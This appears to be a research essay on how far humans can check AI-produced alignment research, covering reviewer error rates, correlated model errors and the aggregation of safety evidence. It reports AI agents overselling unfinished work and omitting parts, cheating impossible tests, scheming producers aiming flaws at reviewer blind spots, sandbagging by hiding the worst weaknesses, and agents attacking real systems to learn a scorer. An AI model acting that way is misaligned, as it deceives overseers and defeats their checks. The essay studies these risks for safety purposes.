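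The human results still show that false acceptance can change a great deal when only the producer changes. The judges saw the same questions under the same time limits, but were much worse at catching one model's wrong answers than the other's. However, the size of the change is not a good basis for predicting what normal training would do.

The two experiments together also suggest that the danger is greatest when the model cannot find the right answer and the ratings cannot reflect it. This was usually the case in the faulty version, so training could improve little except the model's argument. In the corrected version, the model could find the right answer and the ratings could reflect it, so training made the model more accurate. Reading questions are normally like the corrected version. The parts of alignment research that people systematically misjudge may be closer to the faulty one,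 because nobody can give the grader the missing information.

Other studies support the general concern. In the work on debate training, a single model trained against an AI judge kept earning higher scores after its accuracy had begun to fall. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) argues that training on users' approval, such as a "thumbs up", gives an AI an incentive to manipulate susceptible users.

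### Overselling unfinished work

Researchers who use AI agents every day have reported a similar problem. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models.

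Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project, which was to reproduce a published paper about language models and test some further ideas. The model often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. In general, he found that it tended to leave out the harder parts of a task and the parts nobody would immediately notice were missing. It then listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, in a way that implied the task was complete. When he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not.

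A separate AI reviewer helped, but the write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that specific kind of cheating. Agents that cheated and exaggerated sometimes got better reviews while making less real progress, so an overseer who used such reviews to choose among many attempts could end up favouring the dishonest ones.

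Greenblatt suspects that training on hard-to-grade tasks taught the models a general habit of trying to look successful. He doesn't think they were sabotaging his work. His evidence is mostly personal experience, and he says he gives models unusually hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time, which probably makes the problem more common. He gave developers about a 70% chance of greatly reducing this behaviour within a year on work about as difficult and as hard to check as his own. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can test the result.

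Developers have found related behaviour in their own tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. The figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest.

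Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but they matter for research because nobody knows in advance which research problems have a solution. A team that asks for a way to remove all deception from a model may be asking for something no current method can do. An honest AI would report failure, but if an AI reports success on an impossible task and the reviewers accept it, they have accepted a false result.

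An AI becomes harder to rely on when its tasks get harder, even if it is no more persuasive than before. In the calculation above, suppose harder tasks leave only 20% of the submissions sound, and reviewers still accept just 10% of the flawed work. They would accept 190 sound pieces and 80 flawed ones, so about 30% of the accepted work would be flawed.

### Errors unlike human ones

Experienced reviewers save time by looking where people usually make mistakes. In the 2024 experiment, the judges often began by scanning a program for a few common errors, such as reading past the end of a list. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that the trained model made fewer of these errors, so its wrong programs passed this quick check.

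Shortcuts like this also rely on human strengths and weaknesses going together. A person who writes a clear and careful literature review has probably taken some care with the experiment too, but an AI can write an excellent review and then leave out the main comparison. Greenblatt would consider a human colleague who behaved like these models "pathologically dishonest", but he similarly warns that traits that go together in people may not go together in AI systems.

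Bowkis and colleagues call errors that don't resemble human ones "alien mistakes". Such a mistake can be easy to correct once someone sees it, as in their example of a test for scheming whose file name reveals to the model that it is being tested. Others are harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise that another AI wrote its test, even after reviewers had removed every open reference to testing. A human reviewer would probably not think to check for this, because a person wouldn't notice the clues.

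Reviewers can learn to look for alien mistakes once they know about them. They have fewer options if an AI's argument relies on concepts that people don't have, or on rules of thumb that it learned from far more data than anyone could read. Bowkis and colleagues expect that the solution for superintelligence may involve such arguments. They also expect agents to start designing the measures of progress in alignment research, which people design today. The overseer would then need to check both the agents' research and the measure they used to judge it.

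### When the producer is scheming

If an AI is scheming, the overseer needs to know which kinds of flaws the reviewers miss, as well as how often they miss flaws overall. Suppose flaws come in ten kinds, and reviewers always catch nine of them and never catch the tenth. If a careless AI makes all ten kinds equally often, reviewers will accept 10% of its flawed work. Training for approval might make half of its flaws the tenth kind, which would produce the 50% rate in the calculation. A scheming AI that knew about the blind spot could make only flaws of the tenth kind, and reviewers would accept all of its flawed work.

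A low average rate of flaws doesn't help here either. The AI might do honest work on 999 pieces out of 1,000 and put a flaw in the one that decides whether the laboratory releases a model. Only about 0.1% of the accepted work would be flawed, a far better record than the careless AI's. For a scheming producer, the definition of "checkable" therefore has to limit how often reviewers would miss the flaw they are worst at finding, in the work where it would do the most harm. This is much closer to the standard for NP, under which no false certificate passes.

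Carlsmith compares the situation to reviewing an employee. A manager may worry that the employee makes honest mistakes or cares mainly about getting good performance reviews. If the manager suspects the employee of trying to make the company fail, the reviews have to meet a higher standard. An employee who wants a good review only has to hide a flaw until the review is over, while a saboteur needs it to stay hidden afterwards. An AI saboteur may also behave well in a test that would expose an AI that merely wanted approval.

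Scheming also makes success in other fields less reassuring. Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI might do good work in biology and sabotage only safety research. An excellent record for checking methods in biology would then be little evidence that the same methods work for alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing reviewers against an opponent. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. This would be a much better test than one that relied on accidental errors. It would still underestimate the danger from an AI that was better at hiding errors than the agent in the test.

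A scheming AI can also hold back its best work, which Carlsmith and others call sandbagging. Even a perfect check on submitted work would not reveal this. Suppose a team asks an AI to find weaknesses in a plan for monitoring its successor. The AI knows of three and reports the two least serious. Reviewers who check every sentence will find nothing wrong, because everything in the report is true. To notice the omission, they would have to know what the AI could have found, and the report contains no evidence of that.

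The risk that an AI will withhold effort depends partly on whether people can check the full result. A team that can measure how well an AI does a task may be able to train it to do its best. Carlsmith calls the idea that AI systems can't withhold effort in such cases the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis, and leaves open whether it is true. The hypothesis offers less hope for a task like finding every weakness in a plan, because nobody has a complete list to compare the answer with.

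Carlsmith thinks it quite unlikely that current models are scheming, and argues that the first AI systems able to do alignment research at the level of top experts may resemble them in this respect, at least if developers build them fairly soon. He also argues that an AI can contribute to a long research programme without having long-term goals, just as a person can do a week's work on a project that will last decades. Others have told him that any AI capable of serious science would scheme by default. If they are right, developers would have to detect and prevent the scheming, or get useful work from the AI despite it.

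For that last option, Carlsmith expects the overseer to depend heavily on judging the output, since evidence about the AI's motives may be false. He is therefore more hopeful about getting empirical than conceptual research from schemers. He would want to use them only temporarily, to get enough research done to rule out scheming in later systems.

### A good score does not make the work safe

An AI can cause harm while it works, regardless of what it submits. In July 2026, OpenAI gave agents a cybersecurity test with an automatic scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seems to have been learning how the scorer worked.

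Under the mechanical definition, the test was about as checkable as a task can be, because a program decided whether each agent had succeeded. But even a program that was impossible to fool would have rejected the false results only after the attack had happened.

Preventing it would have required tighter limits on the agents' access or someone stopping them in time. A task that people can check perfectly may therefore be unsafe to delegate to an AI with broad access, and quite safe to delegate to one that can only return a line of text.

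### Trusting the producer instead

An overseer who can't check the work well enough could instead rely on evidence that the AI is trustworthy. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping automated alignment research safe and good. An alignment MVP does not require a hand-off, because people may still supervise it. It also need not reach the milestone in Josh Clymer's 2025 essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, which is an AI that people trust to replace human researchers.

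The evidence for such trust would have to be process-focused. One source is how an AI's behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't. Another is transparency, which means finding out what goes on inside the AI. Carlsmith's extreme case is a tool that shows an AI is trying its hardest to do what people want, which would be strong evidence in favour of its work even if nobody could judge the work directly. He also suggests training an AI to imitate a trusted researcher so closely that people could rely on it as they would on that person, though he is very uncertain whether this would work.

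In *Bruce W. Lee's Shortform*, Lee writes that people would ideally be able to inspect an AI's goals, but that this won't be possible any time soon, because developers reinforce a model's values over several stages of training and the values end up deep in its weights. Lee expects laboratories to begin by automating narrow safety tasks, such as running behavioural tests or auditing code for sabotage. Trusting an AI with one such task requires much less evidence than trusting it with all of alignment research.

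The main objection to relying on trust is that people have to check the grounds for it. To decide whether an AI is honest, they need tests of honesty that work, and finding out whether a test works is alignment research, the work they wanted to delegate. If they delegate it to another AI, they need a reason to trust that AI, and so on.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a version of this problem in training. Suppose people want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably grade such designs, so they train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easier to grade. The AI may learn a lot about what makes models honest, and that skill may carry over to designing experiments. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may only become good at predicting bad tests. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to find out which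 has happened. People could develop a theory of how skills carry over that is good enough to predict the result, or they could get better at judging the experiments themselves. Someone would have to check the research behind the theory, whereas people who could judge the experiments would no longer have to rely on trust.

Evidence about the process can also come from the producer. After the July attack, METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the agents' records it evaluated. Its investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

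The problem returns with each new generation of AI. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when people use one model's research to decide whether its successor is safe, they also have to estimate whether they will be able to judge the successor's research well enough to clear the model after that. If each decision had an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, and no later check caught the mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations would be about 40%.

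People face a similar regress when they trust one another, but it usually ends in something they can observe for themselves. Someone who can't judge medicine may trust a doctor because a medical school trained the doctor, and trust the school because an accrediting body approved it. This chain ends in people seeing whether patients get better.

A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay doubted that alignment has such an end point. The reader argued that progress in capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures, such as revenue or the production of chips and electricity, whereas people can evaluate alignment only by their own judgement, which may be faulty. This overstates the difference, since people can directly confirm a demonstrated bug or a model's failure in a test. But those observations mostly show that something is wrong. To conclude that an AI is trustworthy, people also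 have to judge that their tests would have revealed any serious problem.

That judgement is easier when the AI is weak. People can study a model that is bad at deceiving them, give it tasks whose results they can check, and then trust it with slightly different tasks of about the same length and difficulty. An AI that had done well on many year-long research projects might deserve trust with another one like them. This would break the regress for that AI and that kind of project. But its record would be much weaker evidence that it could correctly judge whether a far more capable successor is safe, because that is a different kind of question.

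## Checked parts and an unchecked whole

A single experiment probably won't settle whether a far more capable successor is safe. Someone has to judge this from a large body of research, and every piece can pass its own check even if no one has checked the overall conclusion.

Suppose a laboratory delegates only tasks that are checkable under one of the definitions discussed so far. It scores training methods on benchmarks, checks proofs in Lean, and has engineers try out monitoring software before anyone relies on it. After a year, the laboratory has several hundred sound results. It still has to judge how likely the next model is to be safe given those results, and none of the checks covered that judgment.

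### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues call the laboratory's answer an overall safety assessment. It is a single estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next model is not scheming. It may take the form of a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. A laboratory could even form one implicitly by surveying its research staff.

The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If people gave many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of them should be scheming. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of past days, but a laboratory releases only a few models a year and might never learn which of them were scheming.

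Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways in which an assessment can be badly wrong even if no AI is sabotaging the research. In an output-level failure, some of the research is wrong, for example because a model recognised that it was being tested for honesty. In an aggregation-level failure, every paper is right, including about how uncertain its results are, but people combine the papers wrongly. Checking papers one at a time can prevent only output-level failures.

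### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten rely on the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model learned to imitate from its training text. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but some invented ones show how much this shared assumption can matter.

Suppose an overseer starts out thinking that the model has a 50% chance of scheming. Each paper reports one test. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming model passes half the time, so each pass favours "not scheming" by 2 to 1. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the calculation is short:

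1. A 50% chance means that the odds start at 1 to 1.
2. Each pass doubles the odds in favour of "not scheming". Ten passes multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.
3. At odds of 1,024 to 1, the probability of scheming is 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose the tests work only if the theory is true. Before seeing the results, the overseer gives the theory a 10% chance of being false, whether or not the model is scheming. If the theory is false, a scheming model passes every test too.

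1. A model that isn't scheming passes all ten tests whether the theory is true or false, so the probability of these results is 1.
2. A scheming model passes all ten with probability 1/1,024 if the theory is true and 1 if it is false. The overall probability is 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.101.
3. Since the two possibilities started out equally likely, the probability of scheming is 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9%.

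The risk is more than ninety times as high as first calculated, although none of the papers contains an error. Each could accurately report that its result favours "not scheming" by 2 to 1 if the theory holds. A reviewer of only one paper would have little reason to object, because the assumption hardly changes the answer for a single paper.

| Tests passed | Probability of scheming if the tests are independent | Probability if all depend on the theory |
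|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 4 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9% |

Ninety more papers of the same kind would make almost no difference. Research on the theory itself would help much more. If it reduced the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming after ten papers would fall to about 1%.

The result also depends on how often the tests miss a false theory. If a scheming model would still fail a quarter of them, the probability that the model is scheming would be only about 0.6% after ten passes. The danger is greatest when one mistake makes all the evidence worthless.

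Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about any argument that a disaster is very unlikely. Such an argument gives the probability of the disaster only if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

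The formula gives the same 9% for the ten papers, but after seeing the results, the overseer has to use the updated chance that the theory is false. That chance has risen from 10% to 18%, because a perfect record is more likely when the tests can't catch anything.

One reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues doubted that overseers would be so overconfident. The reader expected people to know that AI-generated research is unreliable and give it less weight, so the main harm would be lost productivity. But this depends on how they discount it. An overseer who counted each paper as 1.26 to 1 instead of 2 to 1 would correctly arrive at about 9% after ten papers. After 100, they would put the odds at about ten billion to one, when the right answer was still 9%. Discounting each paper separately doesn't solve the problem, because the doubt is about an assumption that all the papers share.

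### Where shared errors come from

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they will tend to accept the same bad arguments. Different models trained with the same reward model may all have picked up its biases. Bowkis and colleagues add that human reviewers share biases, and that papers can share methods and concepts. A fault in one tool for examining a model's internals could affect every paper that used it.

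*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

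Some of this agreement may not be peculiar to AI, because people who write such questions often include a tempting wrong answer that human candidates would choose too. But Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. This is some evidence that AIs doing research would be less varied than human researchers, though creative tasks are a poor stand-in for research.

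*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate the problem. Two forecasters who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors on every toss, even though neither has reasoned badly. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

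AI reviewers may be especially bad at catching errors they share with the AI researcher. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt an outside error more readily when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when one model graded others. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models.

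Shared errors are harder to find in a large body of research. An overseer could compare the 45 pairs formed by ten papers for common assumptions, but 1,000 papers form almost 500,000 pairs. Comparing pairs may not be enough, since Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. For example, knowing how one of two tossed coins landed reveals nothing about whether they match, but knowing how both landed settles it. An overseer who also checked every group of three among 1,000 papers would have more than 166 million groups to compare.

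### Independent groups and human review

Human researchers also share mistakes, but science can correct them because different groups work separately, make different mistakes and criticise each other. In the comment under *Alignment is not solved*, someone who appears to be Jacob Pfau argues that science is trustworthy more because of this independence than because of the good judgement of individual scientists. If one model or a few closely related models did most alignment research, the field would lose much of that independence.

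Leike agreed that this is worrying, but he thinks people can respond to a shared error by changing the agents' instructions, as long as they still review the important results. This would work well in the ten-paper example if a reviewer noticed the common theory. The reviewer could ask for tests that don't depend on it, and agents could deliver them quickly, whereas a human field may take decades to correct if its researchers have built their careers on one theory.

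The reply is weaker when nobody notices the error. Reviewing the important results one by one may not reveal what they have in common, and the reviewers may believe the same theory. People also have to decide which results are important. In the example, the important claim was the theory, which might appear in each paper only as a sentence of background.

### Choices that no single check covers

An assessment also depends on research that nobody did and results that nobody reported. Suppose agents design 20 tests for a model that is in fact scheming, and ten of them expose it. The agents conclude that those ten tests were faulty, drop them, and write a paper on each of the ten that the model passed. Another team could reproduce every result in the papers. But an overseer who reads only the papers would see strong evidence that the model is safe, when the full set of results is strong evidence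 that it is dangerous.

Laboratories can partly prevent this by recording every experiment automatically, including the abandoned ones. A program can then check whether the papers account for all of them. Someone still has to judge whether the agents had good reasons to drop a test, since some tests are faulty.

The choice of questions is harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues explain that people who steer research have to judge whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. For example, a laboratory could have 500 sound papers about whether a model lies in conversation and none about how it behaves during a month-long task. Checking those papers more carefully would not reveal the gap.

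Engineers who test self-driving cars face a similar problem. They list the situations that matter, such as a child running into the road at night, and measure how many their tests cover. The same approach would show that month-long tasks were missing from the tests, but only if someone had put those tasks on the list.

Agents may eventually make most of these choices. The commenter who appears to be Pfau expects that agents will develop a sense of what is worth studying after producing many papers' worth of work. Like experienced human researchers, they wouldn't be able to explain it easily, in the commenter's view. People would then have to either follow suggestions they can't evaluate or give up much of the speed that automation offers.

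The overseer also can't read everything. They could ask an agent to select the most important papers, which would leave fewer connections to consider, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the overseer would then be trusting the agent's judgement about what is important. A random selection avoids this and gives a fair idea of the research's typical quality. However, if the overseer reads 30 papers out of 600, there is a 95% chance that the selection leaves out the paper on which the conclusion depends.

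### The chain from one model to the next

Bowkis and colleagues outline a programme in which people first make sure that an initial model isn't scheming, and each model then helps to assess its successor. Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over the chain.

If each assessment is 97% reliable (it has a 3% chance of clearing a scheming model) and errors are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each assessment to be about 99.5% reliable. Assessments may also get harder as models become more capable. If reliability started at 99% and fell by one percentage point with each assessment, the chance of ten successes would be 57%.

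Errors in such a chain are unlikely to be independent. At one extreme, all the risk might come from a single assumption that holds for every generation or for none. The chance of ten successes would then be 97%, rather than the 74% for independent errors. But ten reassuring assessments would be no better evidence than one, because a false assumption could make all ten look equally good.

A single mistake could also make later ones more likely, since a scheming model would then be helping to assess its successor. This doesn't change the 74% figure, which counts only chains without any mistakes, but it does affect whether people can recover from a mistake. A laboratory could have people and older models repeat each assessment without help from the newest model, although they might not understand the newest research well enough.

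Old evidence can also stop applying. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. Many papers might reasonably assume that models can't do this. If a new model could, all those papers would become unreliable at once, including some that had been correct about every earlier model. Similarly, before 2008, banks estimated how often mortgages would default together using data from years when American house prices had mostly risen. When prices fell across the country, far more borrowers defaulted together than the banks had estimated.

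### Mapping the connections

One proposed remedy is to draw the connections between claims as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a claim and arrows show which claims affect the probability of others. A computer can then work out how evidence for one claim changes the probability of the rest. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) proposed using such networks to calculate confidence in a safety case. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea for alignment, and refer to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for building better safety cases.

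For the ten papers, the diagram would need a node for the theory with an arrow to each test result. Given the numbers above, the computer would return 9%. If the diagram left out the theory, the computer would return 0.1%, and the result would look just as rigorous. The people drawing the diagram would also have to supply the 10% chance that the theory is false, which may be impossible to determine by experiment.

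In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied two simpler methods from the same approach to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The argument had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this would be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case.

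One of the methods multiplies the seven probabilities, which is correct only if the components are independent. When an argument needs every component, a shared source of doubt usually makes multiplication too pessimistic, because the components tend to fail together. For the ten papers, ignoring the shared doubt made the estimate far too optimistic. An overseer therefore can't correct for dependence with a rule such as "always lower the estimate".

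Barrett and colleagues suggest estimating the individual probabilities with a version of the Delphi method that uses language models in place of human experts. This makes the numbers easier to reproduce, but similar models could all make the same error.

AI systems can already do the arithmetic of combining evidence very well when they know how the pieces of evidence depend on each other. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models 2,976 puzzles about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources each made three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. Reports from the same source ranged from independent to identical. When the prompt stated exactly how the reports depended on each other, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.1 percentage points of the correct probability on all but two puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5 did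 worse, counting three identical reports from one source as almost three separate ones.

In an exploratory follow-up with 998 of the puzzles, Shao and colleagues described the strength of the dependence only in words. Opus 5.5 then matched the exact answer 319 times and GPT-6.1 Sol 435 times. The models no longer had the numbers they needed, so these results aren't evidence of poor reasoning. An overseer of alignment research usually won't have such numbers either.

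Shao and colleagues also told the models to use only one report from each source. This rule helped Haiku when the reports were strongly dependent. It made the two stronger models' answers worse, except when the reports were exact copies, because they had to ignore some useful evidence.

### A few decisive studies

Another way to limit the problem is to use less evidence. If one experiment could clearly show whether a model was scheming, nobody would have to combine hundreds of papers. Nobody has such an experiment, but Bowkis and colleagues suggest "compactification", in which an agent regularly produces a few new studies that capture the findings of a much larger body of research. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The new studies would be scored on how accurate those predictions were.

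People could read these studies closely and would have fewer connections to consider. But the score measures how well the new studies reflect the original research, which may be wrong. If all the papers were based on a false theory, the best summary would probably be based on it too. The score also can't show that the agents never studied an important question. Bowkis and colleagues present compactification as an idea for future research and report no test of it.

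### Different models and reviewers

A laboratory could also make errors less similar by using models from several companies and reviewers from several fields. Shao and colleagues cite a formula that shows how much this might help. If k sources have normally distributed errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two is ρ, they are worth as much as this number of independent sources:

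k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between reviewers is 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is equivalent to more than two independent ones. If the correlation is 0.1, ten are equivalent to 5.3. Making reviewers more different can therefore help much more than adding similar ones.

Using another company's model may not reduce shared errors enough. In the data Kim and colleagues analysed, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two to seven percentage points more often than two models from different companies, after allowing for other characteristics such as accuracy. Most of the agreement remained when the companies differed. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so this remedy could become less effective as AI improves.

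People from outside the laboratory may add more variety. Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning outsiders to find flaws in the safety case. These outsiders could look for assumptions that many papers share, which reviewers of individual papers aren't asked to do. Bowkis and colleagues propose tests with non-specialists, which could also show whether an oversight method helps people combine connected evidence.

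Varied evidence can help even if the reviewers stay the same. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. Suppose the overseer gets ten more favourable papers that depend on a different theory, which also has a 10% chance of being false. If the two theories are unrelated, the probability of scheming falls from 9% to about 1%, whereas ten more papers based on the original theory would leave it at 9%.

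The overseer has to judge whether the theories are unrelated. Researchers may have developed tests of what a model says and studies of its internals using the same few model organisms. Both could then miss a kind of deception that none of those models had, even if they look like separate evidence.
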